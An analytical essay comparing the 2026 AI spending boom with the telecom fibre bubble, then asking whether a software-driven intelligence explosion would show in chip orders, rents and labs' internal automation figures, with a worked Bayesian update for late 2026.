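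In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko showed that traffic had only about doubled each year since 1997. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, and his colleague Kerry Coffman collected figures from the networks that published them. Traffic on the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States, for example, grew by a steady 88% a year for almost five years. Growth barely sped up even when the network tripled the capacity of a badly congested link.

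Most commercial networks kept their figures private, so "about doubled" covers anything from 70% to 150% growth a year. But Odlyzko also made a check that needed no private data. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Each of the world's internet users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

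Engineers at the large networks mostly knew that the claim was false. According to NANOG's *off-topic*, a summary of what members of the mailing list remembered, some kept quiet to avoid embarrassing a colleague in front of outsiders, and others because the claim helped them ask their employers for money. Managers at AT&T's internet service were telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, while AT&T's own traffic grew fourfold. If both figures had been right, AT&T would have been losing 60% of its market share every year, but its share was doubling. Many of the managers seemed disappointed when Odlyzko told them this, partly because a shrinking share had been a good argument for a bigger budget.

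A company that built enough fibre for one year of growth at the mythical rate had enough for more than three and a half years at the real rate. Traffic kept growing quickly, but the builders had to repay their loans in the meantime, and many of them went bankrupt. Their shareholders and lenders lost heavily, as did suppliers such as Cisco, which wrote off $2.25 billion.

### Assets that can't wait

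John Turner, a financial historian quoted by Mint, calls episodes like these "useful bubbles", because society keeps the infrastructure even if investors lose money. Railway lines and fibre last for decades, so they could still be used when demand caught up. If an accelerator has a useful life of five years, it loses most of its value by sitting idle for four. An AI bust would leave behind buildings and power connections, but the chips, which account for most of the spending, would soon be obsolete.

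A glut of chips would also be shorter because chips have short lives. If companies stopped buying, most of the surplus would disappear within a few years, whereas the unused fibre stayed in the ground.

### Debt and supplier financing

The hyperscalers are much richer than the telecom builders were, and they pay for most of their expansion from profits. CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's forecast that they would spend about $750 billion in 2026 and generate about $778 billion in operating cash. That leaves about $28 billion for dividends, share buybacks and investments in AI labs, so they also borrow. Bank of America expects their spending to exceed their operating cash by about $163 billion in 2027.

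Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds (rated as fairly safe) in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026) reported that they issued $121 billion in all of 2025 and an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026) gives more than $370.7 billion for the same five companies by 4 November. The two 2026 totals probably count different bonds, since the companies are unlikely to have sold $150 billion of bonds in five weeks. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers a wider range of AI-related debt.

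Investors' orders for hyperscalers' bonds fell from nearly five dollars for every dollar sold in February to less than two by July. Companies normally borrow less when interest rates rise, but *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* (Vossos, 2026) reports that in 2026 rates and bond sales rose together. A company might borrow regardless of the rate because it expected enormous returns or because it had already signed contracts it couldn't cancel. Meta, for example, has more than $450 billion of non-cancellable take-or-pay leases, according to *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva.

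Some suppliers also raise money to finance their own customers. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March in connection with its investment in OpenAI (RTTNews, *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast*, 2026), and OpenAI has agreed to buy about $138 billion of computing from Amazon. Broadcom is raising $60 billion to finance chips for Anthropic and others, and it plans a similar deal for OpenAI. Nvidia is using its own balance sheet to support some of its lab customers.

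In the 1990s, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also lent money to the companies that bought from them. Supplier financing can be sensible, since a supplier may know its customers better than a bank does. But if a customer fails, the supplier loses both the money it lent and its future sales to that customer.

### The share falls of October 2026

On 14 October shares in the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave fell by 15.1% and 9.5%, and Oracle's fell by 7.2%. CNA's *AI infrastructure firms slump as US rate hike bets rise* attributes the drop to high inflation figures, which made investors expect higher interest rates. Later in the month, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN had each fallen by well over 30% since the end of September. Meta's shares fell by 7% in a day after it reported spending over $2 billion more than it took in during the quarter. Alphabet's fell by more than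 12% after its results, even though Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year.

A small drop in the value of a neocloud's business can cause a large fall in its share price. Suppose a company owns $100 of equipment and owes $80, which leaves $20 for its shareholders. If the equipment loses 6% of its value, the shareholders have $14 left, a fall of 30%.

The cost of insuring a company's debt is a better guide to how worried investors were, and about whom. Insurance against a default by CoreWeave rose above 11% of the debt per year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a yearly chance of default of about

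11% ÷ (1 − 0.40) ≈ 18%.

The same calculation gives about 5% for Oracle, whose rate is 3.25%, and 2% for Meta, whose rate is 1.24%. These estimates are probably too high, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk. Investors were mainly worried about the companies that had borrowed the most, rather than about AI companies in general.

But Asianet Newsable's report on the sell-off also showed that rents had risen since January for every Nvidia chip in the comparison. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts" and that they lacked capital. He has an interest in saying so because Nvidia sells them chips, but the higher rents support his claim.

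### Full capacity and rising revenue

The finance economist Jessica Wachter told Barron's that fears about AI spending are probably overblown, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's growing revenue shows that people will pay for their services. Demand for AI does differ from demand in the telecom boom. On the Swiss link, capacity grew by 165% a year and traffic by 88%, so the share of the link in use fell by about four fifths in under five years. AI customers, by contrast, have been booking new data centres months before they open.

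However, full capacity today is evidence of demand for the chips that companies ordered a year or two ago. It doesn't show that customers will want the much larger number due in 2028. The railways of the 1830s were profitable just before investors overbuilt in the 1840s. The internet was short of capacity in 1997 because equipment makers and local telephone companies couldn't keep up. The glut came a few years later.

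Falling rents would be the earliest sign that the present boom was going the same way. A dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, so the rent for a given chip would normally fall by about 23% a year. If rents halved within a year while new sites opened on schedule, capacity would be growing faster than demand. A drop in cloud revenue growth from 55% to below 30% would also suggest weak demand, provided that rents were falling too. If rents were still rising, slow growth could mean that providers had run out of chips. Another warning sign would be customers with take-or-pay contracts subletting much of their capacity or asking for delays. By late 2026 some renters were subletting, but rents had not fallen and cloud revenue growth was still accelerating.

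Capital spending would probably be the last of these figures to fall. If AI followed the pattern of the 1840s, it could keep rising for two years after share prices peaked.

### Crashes and booms as evidence about capability

A crash in AI shares need not mean that AI has stopped improving. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1830s after a boom, but the lines built during the boom were paying well a few years later. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) uses that boom as a counterexample to the idea that manias always end in losses. The share falls of October 2026 began with inflation figures, which don't measure what the models can do. A long bust could slow progress later by cutting off the money for larger training runs, but benchmark results would still be the way to detect a stall.

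A boom can also make demand seem to be growing faster than it is. When equipment makers caught up in 1997 and 1998, network capacity grew rapidly, which made the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days more believable. By then, traffic growth had already slowed to about a doubling a year.

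## Whether a software-driven takeoff would show up in hardware spending

Unlike the railway and fibre booms, a software intelligence explosion would need no construction that outsiders could see, so capital spending would be a poor way to detect one. Chip rental prices and share prices could react while it was happening, but only if the lab involved tried to get more chips or the news got out. The clearest evidence would be in the lab's own records.

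### How the loop works

Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research, and the lab's chips can run 10,000 of them at once. If the systems find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the same chips can run 20,000. The lab could instead use the freed computing power to train a better model. Either way, it can put more effort into research without buying more chips. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the remaining problems are harder.

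The equation for software progress in Epoch AI's GATE model includes both effects. In slightly different notation, it is

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The return to software research, r = λ ÷ β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

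If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes 12 months and researchers duplicate no work (λ = 1).

| Return (r) | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
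|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

With a return of 2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months, though real software would reach physical limits first. If automating the research shortened the first doubling to one month, that time would fall to less than four months.

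Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

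Davidson and Houlden also use a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what a million-fold gain might mean. A lab that started with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers working at 30 times human speed could end up with 30 million much more capable ones working at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their own model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

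### Is the return above 1?

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so researchers estimate the return from historical data. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the return is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, including computing power for experiments, triples each year. They list estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.5-fold to tenfold, which give very different returns.

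| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return if effort triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, frontier models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of model development | 2.1 |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year and gets a return of 1.07. The return is above 1 only because the calculation measures effort by research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, and leaves out computing power. If effort tripled each year, the same gain would give a return of 0.84.

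Tadepalli also argues that an explosion requires AI to take over new tasks quickly, as well as get more efficient at those it already does. Standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, some research tasks are beyond AI however many copies run, and these tasks hold back the rest.

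AI seems to be taking over tasks fast enough for a software-driven takeoff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needs a human, and attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to software. These estimates give a return of 3.45 for new tasks, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

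Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model, but chip orders and capital spending provide almost no information about that rate.

### The compute bottleneck

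Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for their experiments. If a lab must test every idea by training a model, having many more ideas won't help much without the chips to test them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. This is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing lab increases its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. A high value means one can easily replace the other, for example because better researchers choose their experiments more carefully. The table shows how much research effort increases when a lab gets more AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, assuming the two inputs have equal weight.

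| Elasticity | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers would only double the research effort on fixed chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that for any elasticity below 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires improvements to get easier to find as they accumulate. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The return to research has to exceed 2 if the elasticity is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, but only 1 if the elasticity is higher.

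Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

They then repeated the calculation with a different input, the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing got cheaper. But the labs didn't replace the experiments with researchers, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

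The estimate of 2.58 is the better guide if tests on small models reliably predict what will work on large ones, because researchers then need little compute. If they have to test ideas near full size, the estimate close to zero is better.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption, which fixes the number of large experiments in advance, could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in the same year. The higher elasticity is also uncertain, because calculating computing prices another way lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89.

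Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so AI could keep easing the compute bottleneck. This works if small experiments are enough, but if experiments have to match the frontier, the same improvement also raises the frontier, and the lab can run no more of them than before.

Fixed hardware could also limit what better algorithms achieve in training. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute times the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. In that example, a lab with 10 units of compute can reach a capability of at most 100, however good its algorithms, until it gets more chips.

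### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This figure comes from two estimates. Raising the index by a point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If the return to research is 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort, so each point has to make research 15% more productive to offset the extra effort needed for the next.

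For the actual gain, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the gain per point was

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 9%.

The engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point.

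But their conclusion that the loop is still too weak also depends on the return to research. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of the present gain. They are more likely right than not, but the evidence doesn't rule out a loop that is already strong enough. They also expect the loop to strengthen, because newer models help researchers much more than early ones did.

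AI could also cause a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of the original, a 1.8-fold gain. Further improvements to that step cannot bring the total gain above twofold. At first, outsiders would find it hard to tell such a burst from an explosion.

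Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may accelerate first on tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code. Customers might then have little reason to buy more AI, so revenue and token counts would stay on trend while research sped up.

### Months against years

Suppose AI takes over a lab's research, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency twice, and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. The software would then become about 1,000 times as efficient in ten months. Chip-packaging tools ordered on the first day would arrive near the end of those ten months, and a new chip factory would still be years from opening. Companies would publish three or four quarterly reports in that time, but the capital spending in them would mostly reflect decisions made before AI took over the research.

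In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish the software loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it expands chip production. Both would eventually show up in hardware orders, but they could follow a software explosion, in which case orders would rise after the largest jump in capability.

A lab can place a hardware order within days, but outsiders may not learn of it until the next quarterly report. Chip rental prices are public sooner, and share prices can move within minutes of a rumour. But all three signals depend on somebody acting on the discovery, and a lab that wanted to keep it secret could reassign chips that serve its customers instead of renting more.

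### DeepSeek and the value of a chip

It is also hard to predict which way prices would move, because better software could lower demand for chips or raise it through the Jevons effect.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In its technical report on the underlying model, V3, DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that AI would need far fewer chips.

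Spending rose despite the crash. Within two weeks, Alphabet said it planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion. Both ended up spending over 20% more than planned. Nvidia's shares were setting new records by the end of June.

A large gain in efficiency therefore need not reduce spending, but DeepSeek did not necessarily cause the increase. Meta had announced a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion three days before the crash, and the other companies were also already expanding. More efficient software also did not visibly raise the value of existing chips that year. In October, H100 rental prices were still well below their 2023 level.

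Investors were also slow to react, doing so a week after R1's release and a month after DeepSeek had published V3's training cost. They would probably take longer to learn of an advance that a lab kept secret.

During a software explosion, a lab would probably want more chips, because its AI researchers would run on them and each chip would produce more research than before. If compute for experiments were the bottleneck, the lab could go much faster only by getting more chips, so it would have a strong reason to outbid everyone else. That bottleneck would slow the explosion but make it easier to see in chip rental prices. Without it, the explosion would be faster and could happen entirely on the lab's existing chips.

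### Traces inside the labs

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. Several use figures that labs already collect to manage their costs. The simplest is the share of research spending that goes to computing:

computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

If a lab spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else, computing makes up 75% of its spending. That share should rise as AI replaces researchers. But if chip rents rose by 50%, the same computing would cost $9 billion and the share would rise to 82%, with no change in the work AI did. Larger training runs or wasteful use of chips would also raise the share.

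Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a breakdown of what the chips are used for. The most useful comparison is between inference for customers and internal inference, such as running coding and research agents for the lab's own staff. Both grow when a company grows, so a rise in internal use relative to customer use is better evidence of automation than a rise in internal use alone.

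| Trace | Other reasons it might rise | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing kept from customers | Fear of competitors, cheaper service | Anthropic spent at least 66% of its computing budget on research, training and internal use in early 2026 |
| Internal use of agents | Waste, cheaper models | OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of research computing in six months |
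| Computing's share of research budgets | Higher rents, larger training runs | Partial figures from company filings |
| Share of research that AI carries out | Generous ratings | Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research computing had risen 100-fold, a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The increase alone doesn't show how large the share became, because it can't have started above 1% but could have ended at 50% or at 0.5%. Anthropic's figure comes from a list of 378 kinds of research task, weighted by staff time. But Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each task Claude did, and it hasn't published the list or the individual ratings.

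Even complete figures could come late, because most of these measures record automation that has already happened. They could also barely reflect the most important change. If AI did 95% of the research but people still had to choose its direction, progress might barely speed up. Automating that last 5% could cause a huge acceleration, even though the measured share of automated research would rise by only five percentage points.

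Labs are unlikely to publish a detailed breakdown of how they use their chips, since competitors would see it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. A monthly total for internal inference would be much better evidence of a software explosion than any published figure on capital spending.

### Does rising spending rule out an explosion?

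Some critics see the boom as evidence against a takeoff. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that if AI were improving itself, improvements should get cheaper, but their cost has been rising. Yearly research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi says this refutes the central mechanism of an intelligence explosion.

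MMLU is a poor measure for this purpose because no model can score above 100%. A hypothetical model that improves from 60% to 76% eliminates 40% of its errors, and one that improves from 88% to 91.6% eliminates 30%, even though its gain in points is less than a quarter as large. The spending figures also come from different market research firms in different years, so they may not all measure the same thing.

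Rising costs are also what the growth equation predicts before an explosion. If the return is 2 and nobody's work is duplicated, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. While people do that research, the bill rises every time. Once AI does it on fixed chips, each chip does twice as much research after every doubling, so the next one takes only

1.41 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71

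times as much chip time. The same software, with the same return, would show rising costs before automation and falling costs afterwards.

El Louadi's evidence suggests that no explosion was under way by November 2025. People had devised the main advances, and AI had contributed little. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. AI was therefore speeding up its own development, but far too weakly for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

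How fast the research needed to double efficiency grows would be a better test than whether it grows. With a return of 0.7, each doubling would take 2.7 times as much research as the last, compared with 1.41 times for a return of 2. This test requires data on efficiency and research effort, which the labs mostly keep private. The strongest evidence against a software explosion would be efficiency growing no faster than before even with AI doing nearly all of a lab's research.

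## Combining the indicators: a worked reading for late 2026

Anyone combining these indicators into one judgement can easily count the same servers several times. With the illustrative numbers below, the evidence available at the end of November 2026 raises the probability of a takeoff from 10% to about 20%. Most of the increase comes from what the labs report about their own research. The boom in spending and orders adds only a few percentage points, but counting it five times would have raised the probability to 36%.

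### The procedure

1. Fix the hypotheses, the date and the starting probabilities.
2. Write down what each hypothesis predicts for each indicator, before looking.
3. Record the latest reading and exactly what it measures.
4. Estimate how probable that reading was under each hypothesis.
5. Group the indicators that share a cause, and count each group once.
6. Multiply the probabilities, then rescale them to add up to 100%.

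This reading is dated 30 November 2026 and again starts with probabilities of 10% for a takeoff, 60% for ordinary growth and 30% for overbuilding. One reasonable test of "a takeoff is near" is whether, at some time before December 2029, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by at least 30 points within twelve months, about twice its recent pace.

People often skip the second step. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Alphabet must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. Anyone who writes that range down now will see in February that $68 billion, though a record, was already expected. The readings were already public when the predictions in the table below were written, so hindsight may have influenced those predictions.

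The third step matters because definitions change the result. Fitzgerald finds that the big four's capex rose 84% in a year. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that spending more than doubled, probably because it includes Oracle and leaves out finance leases. Either definition will do, as long as it stays the same every quarter.

| Indicator | Looks ahead | Latest reading | If a takeoff is near | If growth is ordinary | If companies are overbuilding | How well it discriminates |
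|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big four's capex | About a year | $210 billion in a quarter, up 84% | Steep rise | Rise in step with revenue | Steep rise, then cuts | Weakly |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | 1–3 years | $390 billion, almost eight times a year earlier | Steep rise, premiums for speed | Steady rise | Steep rise, then cancellations | Weakly |
| Memory contracts | Up to 5 years | SK hynix "sold out" through 2029 | Buyers want supply sooner | Long contracts | Long contracts, then renegotiation | Weakly |
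| Texas power queue | 2–7 years | 474 GW | Rise | Rise | Rise, then withdrawals | Hardly at all |
| AI investment's contribution to GDP growth | Not at all | Near zero after imports | Rise | Rise | Rise, then fall | Hardly at all |
| GPU rents | Not at all, but react within days | H100 up about 40% from January to October; one seller cutting Blackwell prices | Rise, even for old chips | Slow fall with spikes | Hard fall | Well, against overbuilding |
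| Cloud revenue | Not at all | Up 55% in a year | Break above trend | On trend | Slower than capacity | Well, against overbuilding |
| Google's API tokens | Not at all | Up about 40% in a quarter | Break above trend | On trend | On trend or slower | Weakly, until they break |
| Capability index | Not at all | Up 14–16 points a year | Faster than computing power explains | On trend | On trend | Strongly, if it breaks |
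| Labs' use of their own chips and models | Not at all | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work | Research crowds out customers | Stable division | Stable division | Moderately |

### What changed in November

Rents are a less clear signal than they were in October. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis report from 25 November that SpaceX, which rents out AI chips, had cut its prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by as much as 35%. Waters takes this as a sign that demand is failing. But rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen since January by 120% in Ornn's data and by about 20% in Silicon Data's. If the whole market fell by 35%, rents would still be 43% above their January level in Ornn's data, but 22% below it in Silicon Data's. SpaceX could also have been correcting prices that were too high.

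Waters also cites a CNBC report that Microsoft is reducing its neocloud partners to a few key suppliers while building more of its own capacity. Microsoft attributed its low third-quarter capex to late deliveries, and the report makes that explanation a little less reassuring for the neoclouds. But Microsoft may want the same number of chips from fewer companies, so the report isn't clear evidence of weak demand.

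Investors have become more doubtful too. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. In PYMNTS's own survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none planned to cut their AI budgets, though that survey ended in July. The calculation should not count either survey separately, because the fund managers were reacting largely to spending that is already in the table, and the executives' budgets will appear in cloud revenue.

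### One order, counted many times

In August, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy 2 million more of its GPUs, CIO Dive reports. A rack of 72 costs about $4.5 million to deploy, so deploying all 2 million would cost roughly $125 billion. Amazon will report that money as capex while the chips arrive. Assuming four fifths of it goes to Nvidia, the same chips will also bring Nvidia $100 billion in revenue.

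To fill the order, Nvidia must buy about $28 billion of parts and factory time, based on the profit margin it expects next year. These purchases are part of its $390 billion of supply commitments. Up to $17 billion of the $28 billion would go to memory makers such as SK hynix, which add it to their own order books. TSMC or its rivals must package at least 140,000 wafers. If most of the chips are Rubins, Amazon also needs 6 to 8 gigawatts of power, and it may request it in more than one place.

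Adding only the four dollar figures gives $270 billion for a $125 billion purchase. The servers then enter the GDP accounts as investment, and largely as imports too. Econbrowser notes that the American goods deficit reached $149.5 billion in October, well above forecasts, and that capital goods imports had risen, though the data don't yet show how much of that rise came from computers.

The demand for these chips also overlaps. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investment site. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, worth at least $248 billion, could make up more than 40% of it. The labs' spending plans include the same contracts, and Amazon owns part of both labs.

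Several indicators can depend on the same supplier. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia secured 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI at a campus in Portsmouth, Ohio. Tom's Hardware reports $105 billion of Nvidia credit support for what appears to be the same campus, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. The project might not have gone ahead without Nvidia's guarantee, so the power, the leases and the chips that follow may not be independent signs of confidence. Nvidia is also a cloud customer, so some of the demand that cloud companies report may come from their own chip supplier. According to Hardwareluxx, Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in a quarter.

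The effect on a forecast can be enormous. Suppose five signals are each twice as likely if a takeoff is near as they are otherwise. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. If five independent signals each double the odds, they become 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%. If all five signals reflect a single decision, the odds double only once, and the probability rises to 18%.

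Most real signals fall between these extremes. The correct calculation for two signals, A and B, under any hypothesis is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

Once Amazon has ordered 2 million GPUs, Nvidia's purchases from its suppliers are very likely to rise whatever the reason for Amazon's order, so this second signal has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio can differ a little from 1 if a supplier makes its own judgement, for example by paying for a new factory without a customer's guarantee.

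### The update

The first five rows of the summary table therefore form one group, building plans, while cloud revenue and API tokens form a second, usage. The estimate for rents is conditional on usage. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements.

| Evidence | If a takeoff is near | If growth is ordinary | If companies are overbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building plans | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
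| Paid usage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rents, given that usage | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Capability index | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labs' own use of AI | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.013 |

Capex is growing faster than cloud revenue, which would be slightly surprising in an ordinary industry but not before a takeoff or during overbuilding. Paid usage has grown faster than overbuilding would easily explain, but it has stayed on trend, so it doesn't help distinguish a takeoff from ordinary growth. Compute rents also count against overbuilding, though less than they did before SpaceX's price cut.

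The capability index is mild evidence against a takeoff, because progress has stayed on trend but a takeoff could still follow two more years of steady gains. The labs' own use of AI suggests that a takeoff is more likely. A ratio of 2 may seem low after such a jump in the share of research that Claude leads, but Anthropic rated its own progress, and it may also favour research over customers because it fears a competitor.

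Multiplying each product by its starting probability gives 0.0058 for a takeoff, 0.0194 for ordinary growth and 0.0039 for overbuilding. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 20%, 67% and 13%.

### Which judgements drive the result

The next table changes one judgement at a time. When the starting probability of a takeoff changes, ordinary growth stays twice as likely as overbuilding. (Rounding makes one row add up to 101%.)

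| Change | Takeoff | Ordinary growth | Overbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Start with 2% for a takeoff | 4% | 80% | 16% |
| Start with 30% for a takeoff | 49% | 43% | 9% |
| Ignore the building plans | 16% | 73% | 11% |
| Ignore the labs' own use of AI | 11% | 74% | 15% |
| Count the building plans five times | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Rents fall hard across the market | 8% | 51% | 41% |

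The result depends most on the starting probability, which none of these indicators can provide. Two readers who start at 2% and 30% will still disagree strongly after accepting the same evidence. Hundreds of billions of dollars of planned construction change the result by only four points, while the labs' own figures, which outsiders can't check, change it by nine.

The last row assumes probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for a general fall in rents. Such a fall would triple the estimated probability of overbuilding, so the SpaceX cut is worth following up even though it barely changes the result today.

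### Combinations that discriminate better

Chan and colleagues argue that their measures of research automation work best in combination, because each can make up for another's weaknesses. The same is true of spending data, where two weak signals can together form a strong one if one rules out the ordinary explanation for the other.

A jump in capability might come from a larger training run, and a lab might withdraw capacity from customers because it fears a rival. But if capability rises much faster than training compute can explain, and the lab responds by taking chips away from paying customers, its own research has probably become unusually productive. Suppose the first event has a 30% chance if a takeoff is near and 5% otherwise. Given the first, the second has a 50% chance if a takeoff is near and 10% otherwise. The combined ratio is

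(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10) = 30,

which would raise a 10% probability to 77%. These numbers are invented too.

The sign of overbuilding is orders rising while both rents and paid usage fall. A chip shortage could explain falling usage, and better chips could explain falling rents, but neither explains both. In late November, orders were rising and one large seller had cut its prices, but paid usage was still growing quickly.

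Orders could also fall while capability and paid usage both grew faster. That would suggest that better software had reduced the need for chips, and a reader who watched only spending would wrongly conclude that the boom had failed.

### Thresholds for 2027

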